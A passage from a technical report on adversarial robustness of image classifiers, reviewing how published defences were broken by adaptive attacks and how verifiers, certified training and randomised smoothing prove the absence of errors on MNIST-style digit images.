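Defensive distillation was an early example. It trains a network in a way that produces very large logits. If the correct digit's logit exceeds every other by 300, the other digits have probabilities of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The slope of the loss is then exactly zero for every pixel, so FGSM has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's answer, but it reduces the gap to 3 and makes the slope nonzero again.

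Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used this trick on MNIST, along with two other small changes to a standard attack. They got the distilled network to give a wrong digit of their choice on 96.4% of the images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. The defence had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The attacks with the κ parameter, which work on logits and so avoid the rounding problem, later succeeded on every image.

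Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference relied on hidden gradients. They broke six completely and one partly. When a defence included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, they ran the step normally to calculate the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. When a defence randomly changed the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences ran a long internal calculation that made the gradient vanish or explode, and for these they rewrote the problem in different variables.

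The attacks only partly broke one defence, the one tested on MNIST, which kept an accuracy of 55%. Defences that claimed robustness on both MNIST and a harder dataset were tested only on the harder one.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that use only outputs do better than attacks that use the weights.
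- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger bound does not make attacks more successful.
- Some images survive even when the attacker can change them without limit.

The undefended classifier that Hummel and colleagues tested shows none of the signs of gradient masking that their results can reveal. PGD does better than FGSM at every bound above zero, and both attacks get steadily stronger as ε grows.

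Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence that rounds each pixel to one of 16 grey levels. At ε = 0.15, it raised accuracy under PGD from 32.47% to 46.56%. However, they had made the adversarial examples for the undefended network. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence with knowledge of how it works.

Even adaptive attacks can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of 13 published defences using only known techniques. The defences' inventors had already tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. No single attack worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

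A more recent case is "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence for colour photographs. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. Its inventors had tested it with AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) repeated that test at ε = 8/255 and then built a stronger attack step by step.

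| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averages over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average to make the adversarial examples, then testing them on the full defence. CrossMax had been obscuring the gradient. The results come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the fall from 61.8% to 11.3% is far too large to be sampling error.

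Attacks can contain mistakes too. The first version of the re-evaluation allowed changes ten times larger than the bound, a bug that one of the defence's inventors found. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to test them against the original defence. This safeguard is useful for any attack because checking the size of a change is much easier than finding the change.

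### Why there are errors so close to most images

Many small changes can add up in the linear scorer, but real networks are not linear. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a related result for convolutional networks with random weights. For a suitable input, a single gradient step of bounded length reverses the network's answer with at least 95% probability.

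With high probability, the network's output is no larger than some constant a. The gradient has a length of at least some constant C and changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C of the input, so the slope stays at 2C/3 or more throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore shifts the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, and the sign flips. The single-step version takes extra work but uses the same idea.

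The required distance does not grow with the number of inputs d, while the length of a typical input grows in proportion to √d. The change relative to the input shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. This distance is measured in L2, however. For an input of MNIST's size, 1/√784 is about 3.6%, which must still be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

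"Most networks" here means most random choices of weights, but trained weights are far from random. The proof also covers only networks with two classes, a fixed number of layers, and smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU. The relative distance holds when most input values are well away from zero, but in a digit image with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, most pixels are 0. The theorem makes nearby errors less surprising, but it does not predict how many a trained digit classifier has at ε = 0.1.

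### Whether stability under mild changes reveals confident errors

If errors are fragile, it might be possible to detect them by changing the image slightly and seeing whether the answer changes. Flek and colleagues found some support for this on digits. They attacked about 200 misclassified images and 200 correctly classified ones, and the network's confidence fell much faster on the misclassified ones. But misclassified images often have small margins before any attack, so the margin alone might have identified many of them.

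In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether stability adds information beyond the margin. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and a little noise, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. They measured error detection as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

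Among answers with at least 90% confidence, stability scored 0.508 and the margin scored 0.773. Each run had only about 15 errors in this group, so the individual runs are noisy, but Kalita and Singh have a good explanation for the result. An answer can change only if the margin is no more than √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The mild changes to ordinary images moved the logits about as far for correct answers as for wrong ones with the same margin. Whether an answer flipped therefore depended mostly on the margin, which is available without extra tests.

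Stability was more useful against deliberate attacks. For CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh combined the stability of the answer and of its confidence into one score, which separated unaltered images from PGD-attacked ones at 0.83 for ε = 2/255, compared with 0.37 for confidence alone. Confidence did worse than guessing because the attack made the network more confident in its wrong answers than it usually was in its correct ones.

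An attacker who knows about the detector can search for stable errors. At ε = 4/255, plain PGD fooled the networks on 98% of images, and the detector scored 0.81. When the attack gave some weight to stability, it still fooled them on 70% of images, and the detector's score fell to 0.67. With a much heavier weight, the score dropped to 0.09, but the attack worked on only 6% of images. The detector therefore makes this kind of adaptive attack harder but does not prevent it. Kalita and Singh did not try stronger attacks, and they tested photographs and retinal scans but not handwritten digits.

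## How a verifier proves that no error exists within the bound

A verifier can rule out errors that attacks might miss because it analyzes all the images within the perturbation bound at once instead of testing them one by one. It calculates how far the correct digit's margin over the other digits could fall across those images. If the margin always stays above zero, no adversarial example exists within the bound.

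### The query

Let c be the correct digit. For each of the nine wrong digits w, the verifier has to find the maximum of z(w) − z(c) over all images within the bound.

For each wrong digit, the verifier maximizes that digit's score minus the correct digit's score over all images within the bound. An attacker faces much the same problem but needs only one image that the network misclassifies, while the verifier has to prove that no image within the bound gives a higher value. If the maximum is negative for all nine wrong digits, the network is robust on the original image. If it is positive for any of them, the image that reaches the maximum is an adversarial example. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the test in this form.

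Finding the exact maximum can take too long, so many verifiers calculate an upper limit on it instead. A negative limit still proves that no error exists within the bound, but a positive one is inconclusive because the true maximum may still be negative.

Other verifiers look for the smallest value of the correct digit's margin over a wrong digit, z(c) − z(w), which must be positive. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to build the subtraction into the network by replacing the last layer's ten weighted sums with one, whose weights are the correct digit's weights minus the wrong digit's. This gives tighter results than bounding the two logits separately, because anything that raises both equally cancels out.

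A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods work. The inputs are x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.2. With d = x₁ − x₂, the correct class has a margin of

ReLU(d) − ReLU(d + 0.1) + 0.2.

On the original input, d is 0.2, so the margin is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.1 and the answer is correct. Within the bound, x₁ can range from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6, so d ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. The verifier must determine whether the margin can fall to zero or below.

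### Encoding a ReLU

A mixed-integer program asks for the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Convolutions and fully connected layers are already linear, but each ReLU needs an extra variable to record its state. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z stays between l and u for every permitted image. Tjeng and colleagues describe it with four inequalities:

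y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

The four inequalities allow exactly the two states of a ReLU. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then requires the input z to be zero or less. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be zero or more.

If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU's state is known and the variable a is unnecessary. In the small network, both ReLUs are undecided, because d ranges from −0.2 to 0.6 and d + 0.1 ranges from −0.1 to 0.7.

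Solvers usually begin by relaxing the problem, letting a take any value from 0 to 1. The permitted combinations of z and y then fill a triangle instead of following the ReLU's bent line. For example, at d = 0 the first ReLU's output can be anything up to 0.15, although its real output is 0. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve and still gives a valid limit on the margin, but that limit may be too loose to prove anything.

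Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show that the relaxation gets worse when a ReLU has many inputs. The four inequalities use only the total that enters the ReLU, not the individual inputs. For example, a ReLU might add up 784 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If half the inputs are 0.1 and half are −0.1, the total and the true output are both 0, but the relaxed encoding allows an output of up to 39.2.

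To fix this, Anderson and colleagues derive extra inequalities that involve the individual inputs. There are too many to list in advance, so their program adds only those that the current solution violates. On verification problems for MNIST classifiers, this method made a commercial solver orders of magnitude faster.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get the values of l and u that the encoding needs. The verifier starts with each pixel's lowest and highest permitted values, then works through the network layer by layer. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the lowest inputs and negative weights by the highest.

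In the small network, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.6, and the second's between 0 and 0.7. The lowest margin that these ranges allow is 0 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5, so interval arithmetic cannot establish whether the network is robust. No input can produce this margin, because d would have to be zero or negative for the first output to be 0, and 0.6 for the second to be 0.7. But once the verifier has replaced the outputs with ranges, it can no longer rule this combination out.

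Interval bounds are exact for the inputs to the first layer of ReLUs, since the pixels vary independently, but they usually get looser in later layers. A tighter method solves two linear programs for each later ReLU, one for the lowest and one for the highest input that the relaxed constraints allow. This is slower, so Tjeng and colleagues use it only when interval arithmetic can't show that the ReLU is always active or always inactive. On their certified digit network at ε = 0.1, using linear programs for every bound would have raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds.

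Loose bounds make verification far slower. In another test, Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. The verifier then has to treat every ReLU as undecided, even one whose input is always positive. The average time per image rose to 4,598 seconds, or about 77 minutes.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds track how each quantity depends on the inputs. In CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, the verifier replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines that bound it from below and above. It then works backwards from the margin to the pixels, choosing for each ReLU the line that gives a valid lower limit on the margin.

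In the small network, the margin rises with ReLU(d), so the verifier needs a line below that ReLU. Any line αd with α between 0 and 1 will do. The margin falls as ReLU(d + 0.1) rises, so here the verifier needs a line above it. The tightest one joins the two ends of the range and equals 0.875(d + 0.2). Putting both lines into the formula gives

margin ≥ αd − 0.875(d + 0.2) + 0.2 = (α − 0.875)d + 0.025.

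If α is 1, the limit is lowest at d = −0.2, where it is exactly 0. This is much better than −0.5 but does not exclude a tie. If α is 0.875, the d term disappears and the margin is at least 0.025 everywhere, which proves that the network is robust on this input. The choice of slopes can therefore determine whether the verifier proves robustness or returns no answer.

For an image, the result is a linear expression with one coefficient A(i) per pixel. If we ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, its lowest value within the bound is

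its value on the original image − ε × (the sum of |A(i)| over all pixels).

The fast gradient sign method relies on the same calculation. In verification, the linear expression never exceeds the network's true margin, so a positive result means that the margin is also positive. On digits, a verifier can get a tighter limit by taking into account that black pixels can only become brighter.

### Branch and bound

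When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, usually by fixing an undecided ReLU in each of its two states, and bound each case separately. It discards a case if the lower limit on the margin is positive. Otherwise it splits the case again, continuing until no cases remain or it finds an adversarial example. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the answer is exact, so the method always finishes in principle, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

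One split gives the exact minimum for the small network:

- If d is zero or more, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The margin is d − (d + 0.1) + 0.2, which is 0.1 for every input.
- If d is zero or less, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives at most 0.1. The margin is at least 0 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1.

The second ReLU is still undecided in the second case, but the verifier doesn't need to split it because the limit is already positive. Interval arithmetic would still fail after splitting because it bounds the two ReLUs separately, which gives a limit of −0.5 in the first case.

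| Method | The margin is at least | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds with α = 1 | 0 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds with α = 0.875 | 0.025 | Proved |
| One split, then linear bounds | 0.1 | Proved, and exact |

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, combines these ideas. As Ladner and colleagues report, it adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, feeds the splits back into the linear bounds and does most of the work on a graphics card. For smaller networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

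Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, fixing the variable a to 0 or 1 for one ReLU at a time. On the certified network at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues' solver explored fewer than two cases per image on average, and none for at least half of the images, so they could settle every test image and compute an exact error of 4.38%.

### Proving that there are no confident errors

An ordinary proof excludes every wrong answer, including low-confidence ones. A wrong answer with at least 90% confidence must have a logit at least ln 9 (about 2.2) above each of the other nine, so a verifier can exclude these confident errors by proving that no wrong digit can have that lead. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves the general version, that a confidence of at least δ requires a lead of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) over every other class. These conditions are linear in the logits, so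 a verifier can add them to the query without encoding softmax.

Ruling out high-confidence errors can be much easier than ruling out all errors. In the small network, interval arithmetic showed that the correct class's margin is at least −0.5, so the wrong class can lead by at most 0.5. With only two classes, that lead corresponds to a confidence of 62%. Interval arithmetic is the crudest method and cannot be used to determine whether this network makes an error within the bound, but it does prove that the network never assigns 90% confidence to the wrong class there.

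With ten digits, the test is stricter than necessary. A wrong digit that leads each of the other nine by exactly ln 9 has a confidence of only 50%, so a verifier may return an image that meets the condition but is not a confident error. Running the network on that image shows its true confidence, but does not rule out a more confident error elsewhere within the bound. The problem is smaller at higher thresholds. For 99% confidence, the required lead is ln 99, which guarantees a confidence of at least 91.7%.

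Most published work on verification with confidence goes beyond individual images. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee for every possible input in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. A network can't give the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs unless it gives that answer for all inputs, because otherwise some nearby inputs fall on opposite sides of a boundary between classes. They therefore require agreement only when the network classifies at least one of the two inputs with high confidence.

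Their verifier analyses two copies of the network side by side, one for each input. It approximates the top class's confidence from its lead t over the runner-up. With n classes, the confidence lies between 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−t)) and 1/(1 + exp(−t)). These limits are equal for two classes but can be as much as 0.5 apart for ten, which would seriously limit the verifier on digits. With ten classes, for example, a lead of ln 3 allows any confidence from 25% to 75%.

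The experiments used networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets of personal records, with no images. On a credit-risk dataset, the verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the network robust at thresholds above 0.75.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement further by counting a disagreement only when the network is confident about both inputs. If a small change to an image moves the network's answer from dog at 95% confidence to cat at 60%, this is a failure under the older definition. It is acceptable under the newer one with a threshold of 80%, on the grounds that a careful user would send the uncertain answer to a person for review. The newer definition is close to this report's definition of a confident error, but it also requires the original answer to be confident.

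Their program, TwoSafe, bounds the difference between the two runs directly. Suppose two inputs each range from 0 to 1 and differ by at most 0.1. TwoSafe starts with a difference between −0.1 and 0.1 and carries that range through the network. Subtracting the inputs' ranges would instead allow a difference from −1 to 1. TwoSafe checks confidence using the ln(δ/(1 − δ)) threshold.

TwoSafe proved the newer property at a threshold of 0.9 in about 11 seconds on a network that recognises human activities from sensor data, but it ran out of time on the older property. The network has 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs. The bound was 0.01 on inputs scaled from −1 to 1, equivalent to 0.005 on the scale used for digits.

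Higher thresholds can also save time. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, TwoSafe took 6,355 seconds at a threshold of 0.7 and 146 seconds at 0.99, over a limited part of the input range. Athavale and colleagues did not test digit classifiers. A proof for one digit image would be simpler in that the verifier needs only one copy of the network, because the original image is fixed.

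A proof that there are no confident errors depends on the scale of the network's logits. A network with very small logits may never reach 90% confidence, so it would pass the test on every image without being any more robust. To interpret such a proof, readers need to know how often the network gives confident answers to unaltered images.

### Provably minimal adversarial examples

A complete verifier can also measure how good an attack is. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues start with an altered image from the Carlini-Wagner attack. They use the verifier Reluplex to check whether a smaller change would produce the same wrong digit, then repeat the check at larger or smaller distances. They stop when the range that must contain the true minimum distance is narrower than 0.001.

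They used a fully connected digit classifier with three layers of 24 neurons and 97% accuracy, along with an adversarially trained copy. For each of ten test images, they searched for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 90 searches per network. They repeated the experiment with L1 distance, the sum of all the pixel changes. The averages below cover only the searches that finished.

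| Network and distance | Finished searches | Distance found by the attack | True minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that the attack often comes within 6.6% to 13% of the true minimum. Their tables give averages of about 6.3% to 12.3%, excluding the setting where only six searches finished, but individual results sometimes missed by 30% or 40%. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Random starting points did not help much, but a small step towards the true minimum was enough to set the attack in the right direction.

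These misses matter most when the nearest adversarial example is only just within the bound. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest change that caused an error was close to the bound ε.

Fast, incomplete verifiers can underestimate a network's robustness by more than attacks overestimate it. On MNIST networks that had not been trained for easy verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete method certified less than half of the true minimum L-infinity distance to an adversarial example. Such a method might certify a network only up to ε = 0.05 when the network is robust up to 0.1.

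Carlini and colleagues also used exact minimums to test adversarial training. In the 35 L-infinity searches that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. They call this a 423% improvement, but 423% is the ratio of the new distance to the old one, so the increase is 323%.

This was strong evidence that adversarial training had done more than hide the gradient, because no future attack can find an error closer than a proven minimum. But the evidence comes from ten images and a very small network, and the cases where the search finished may not be typical of the rest. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the minimum distance, by an average of 12.8%. The averages are also for errors that produce a specific wrong digit, whereas an attacker who will accept any wrong digit needs only the closest of the nine.

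Reluplex finished more than twice as many L-infinity searches on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one, which Carlini and colleagues could not explain. Tjeng and colleagues reported that proofs were slow for adversarially trained networks, but they were comparing them with networks that had certified training, so the two results are consistent.

### Certified training

Adversarial training and certified training both try to reduce the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any permitted change to a training image can cause. Calculating it exactly at every step would take too long, so in adversarial training developers use the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower limit on the worst case. In certified training, they calculate an upper limit, using bounds similar to those above, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

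If the upper limit is low, the true worst case must also be low. Training also favours weights that give tight bounds, which makes proofs easier. On Tjeng and colleagues' certified network, bounds alone ruled out an average of 6.6 of the nine wrong digits per image, compared with 3.1 on the adversarially trained network of the same design, so the solver had fewer digits left to check.

A larger network can have lower error on both unaltered and adversarial images. Tjeng and colleagues tested a certified digit network with 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many as the smaller one. It misclassified 1.19% of the unaltered images, and its true adversarial error at ε = 0.1 was between 2.73% and 2.74%. Bounds of the kind used in its training had only shown that the adversarial error was at most 4.45%. They failed to certify about 170 test images that a slower verifier could prove safe.

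A network with certified training can still be hard for some verifiers. Another digit network had just 500 ReLUs, but its developers trained it with a different kind of bound, a semidefinite relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues could only place its true error between 14.36% and 30.81%. For 372 images on which their solver ran out of time, the semidefinite bound proved that no error exists within the allowed perturbation.

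The training guarantees nothing about new images, so each one needs its own check. When the correct label is unknown, the check can only prove that the network's answer would stay the same after any permitted change, not that the answer is correct.

Some classifiers run this check on every input. One approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. If a margin can fall by at most K for each unit of distance, any margin greater than K × ε is safe. The program rejects inputs with smaller margins. The check is very fast, but an estimate of K that is too low would produce false certificates.

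A program that certifies robustness can be wrong even when the mathematics behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier certifiers were unsound in ways that someone could exploit. One cause was approximate algorithms that do not guarantee a safe value. The researchers wrote a replacement and verified its code with a separate proof tool. Rounding in computer arithmetic adds further problems for large networks.

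### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size. To classify an image, the program makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network's answer on a single image.

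Suppose the network gives the correct answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of r, the noisy copies of the old and new images still overlap, which limits how far p can fall. In the worst case, the new share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The correct answer keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that r must be less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

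With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, no change with an L2 distance of up to 0.58 can alter which digit wins the vote. If we treat the share of votes as confidence, we can also calculate how large a change a confident error requires. A wrong digit can win 90% of the votes only if the correct digit's share falls to 10% or less, which requires a distance of at least 0.90. A change between 0.58 and 0.90 might therefore make the vote wrong, but not with 90% confidence.

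The program can only estimate p from a sample, so there is a small chance that a certificate is false. Sampling also limits the distance the program can certify. Even if the classifier labels all of 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the program can only conclude with 99.9% statistical confidence that p is at least 99.993%. That gives a distance of 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example.

These L2 distances are hard to compare with the L-infinity bounds that most verifiers use. Changing all 784 pixels by ε produces an L2 distance of 28ε, so an L2 guarantee of 0.58 covers every L-infinity change only up to an ε of about 0.02. But it also covers changing a single pixel by 0.5, which a proof for ε = 0.1 does not.

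### Bounds on features instead of pixels

A correct proof can establish a different property from the one a reader has in mind. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional digit classifiers. It runs an image through the convolution and pooling layers, stores the resulting features, and allows each feature to change by up to δ. Reluplex then checks only the fully connected part of the network.

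For one image of a 6, the check found no error at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.3 the network could classify the features as a 5, and at δ = 0.5 also as an 8. A δ of 0.2 does not mean that each pixel can change by 0.2, although these values look like the pixel bounds common in work on MNIST.

Small changes to pixels can add up to a larger change in a feature. If all 25 weights in a 5 by 5 filter are 0.2, raising every pixel under it by 0.1 raises the feature by 0.1 × 0.2 × 25 = 0.5. A proof that covers feature changes up to δ = 0.2 would not cover this image.

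The check can also report errors that no image could cause. Neighbouring features depend on some of the same pixels, so they cannot all change independently. Xu and colleagues therefore try to convert each set of altered features back into an image, and discard the set if they cannot find one. When many images are possible, they choose one with the largest or smallest sum of pixel values. This does not keep the image close to the original, and they do not report how much its pixel values have changed.

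Comparing δ between networks is also unreliable. Xu and colleagues retrained their classifier on altered images and repeated the check at δ = 0.6. The number of possible wrong digits fell from five to two for one image of a 1, and from two to none for one image each of a 3 and a 6. But retraining can change the scale of the features. If every feature were multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights were divided by ten, the network would give the same answers, but the same δ would cover a range only a tenth as wide relative to the features. To prove robustness within a pixel bound, a verifier has to start from the pixels and include the convolution and pooling layers, as Tjeng and colleagues' encoding does.

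## The case against MNIST: defences that depend on how the digits look

A digit classifier can be robust mainly because of how the digits look. Most pixels in an MNIST image are close to black or white, and the area around the digit is almost always empty. Critics argue that a defence can use either property to score well under attack, and that such a score means little for photographs, which have neither. Their best evidence comes from the most successful early defence on MNIST and from detectors that worked on digits but not on photographs.

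### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat adversarial training as two nested problems:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of the highest loss that any change within ε can cause.

The inner problem is the attacker's, and the outer one is the developer's. They approximate the inner problem with PGD, which takes many small steps along the gradient. Training repeats three steps:

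1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD on each image, from a random start within ε, to find an altered image with a high loss.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true worst case. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLUs have a kink and PGD can stop at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The altered images were far apart, but their losses were almost the same. That suggests other gradient attacks would not do much better, though a rare image with a much higher loss could still exist.

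The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM at a large ε, the network learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Very small networks failed to learn and predicted the same digit for every image.

The main digit network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" has two convolution layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack at ε = 0.3. With adversarial training at the same bound, it scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 95.6% under FGSM. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under a single PGD run of 40 steps and to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. The last figure is only an upper limit on its true accuracy under attack, but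 it is remarkable given that every pixel can change by almost a third of its range.

### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues then looked at the weights to see how the network did it. The first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of those had a single nonzero weight. A filter with one weight cannot detect an edge or a stroke. It multiplies each pixel by a constant α, and the ReLU that follows turns the result into a threshold:

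output = ReLU(αx − β).

Any pixel darker than β/α gives an output of exactly zero. The table shows what an attacker can do to the output at ε = 0.3 when α is 1 and β is 0.3.

| Original pixel | Original output | Pixel under attack | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 |
| Dark grey (0.2) | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 |
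| White (1) | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

Raising a black pixel by the maximum of 0.3 gives an output of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the later layers receive the same value as before. The attacker can still dim the strokes, but a dimmed white pixel has an output of at least 0.4, compared with 0 for the background.

Thresholding removes much of what makes small changes dangerous. In the linear scorer used earlier to explain FGSM, the weights have an average size of 0.05 and the correct digit has a margin of 3. Brightening 192 black pixels by 0.3 would shift that margin by 192 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 2.88, nearly all of it. If the image is thresholded first, the same changes don't affect the margin.

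The threshold would be much less useful on a photograph, where many pixels are some shade of grey. The table's middle rows show that changes to grey pixels get through the filter. The filter also erases every difference between shades darker than the threshold, which does little harm to a digit but could remove most of the detail from a shadow.

Thresholds may also explain why the network's accuracy falls sharply once ε rises slightly above 0.3. Once black pixels can cross the threshold, the attacker can use the whole background.

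### Learned or built by hand

Mądry and colleagues point out that they did not build any of this into the network, and that two copies with different random starting weights both learned thresholds through adversarial training. When they tried adding the thresholds and the network's other unusual features by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image. On this account, the thresholds are only part of what adversarial training achieved.

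Other attempts to build the defence by hand worked better. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that a standard convolutional network with no adversarial training was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' model when its inputs were rounded to pure black or white. It calls the rounding a simple "closed-form" solution that the near-binary images make possible.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, replaced the first convolution layer with two fixed thresholds. With otherwise ordinary training, the network came close to the best published robustness at ε = 0.1. They saw no significant difference when they tried thresholds on CIFAR-10. Three researchers, including Mądry, worked on both this paper and the original defence, so the claim that robustness on MNIST is "a particularly easy case" comes partly from the people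 whose result it qualifies.

These findings conflict less directly than they seem to. Schmidt and colleagues' claim concerns ε = 0.1, while Mądry and colleagues worked mainly at 0.3 and give few details of their failed attempt. Still, it is hard to maintain that hand-built thresholds do not work.

### Why black-and-white images are easier to defend

Schmidt and colleagues support their experiments with two mathematical models of a dataset. Each model has two classes, and each image is a list of d numbers.

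In the first model, the images of one class are a fixed pattern θ plus random Gaussian noise, and those of the other class are −θ plus noise. Even when the noise is quite strong, a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error. Training one that stays accurate under any change of up to ε per number takes far more data. Every learning method, whatever its network or training procedure, needs at least ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor.

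In the second model, every number is either +1 or −1. Each image is a copy of its class's pattern in which some numbers have flipped at random. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but now it is also enough for robustness. A change smaller than 1 cannot turn a positive number negative, so a threshold at zero recovers the original image exactly:

- An attacker with ε = 0.6 can change +1 to anything between 0.4 and 1.6, and the threshold returns +1.
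- The same attacker can change −1 to anything between −1.6 and −0.4, and the threshold returns −1.

A linear classifier has no threshold and still needs many more examples in this model, which shows that the threshold is doing the work.

When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the limit of 1 becomes 0.5. The usual MNIST bound of 0.3 is well below that. No classifier could be robust above 0.5, because an attacker allowed that much change could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

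Real digits fall between the two models, though much closer to the second. With thresholds added, networks needed far fewer MNIST training images to reach a given level of robustness, as the theory predicts. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that many of the successful defences on MNIST work because of thresholds.

### Weakness under other kinds of change

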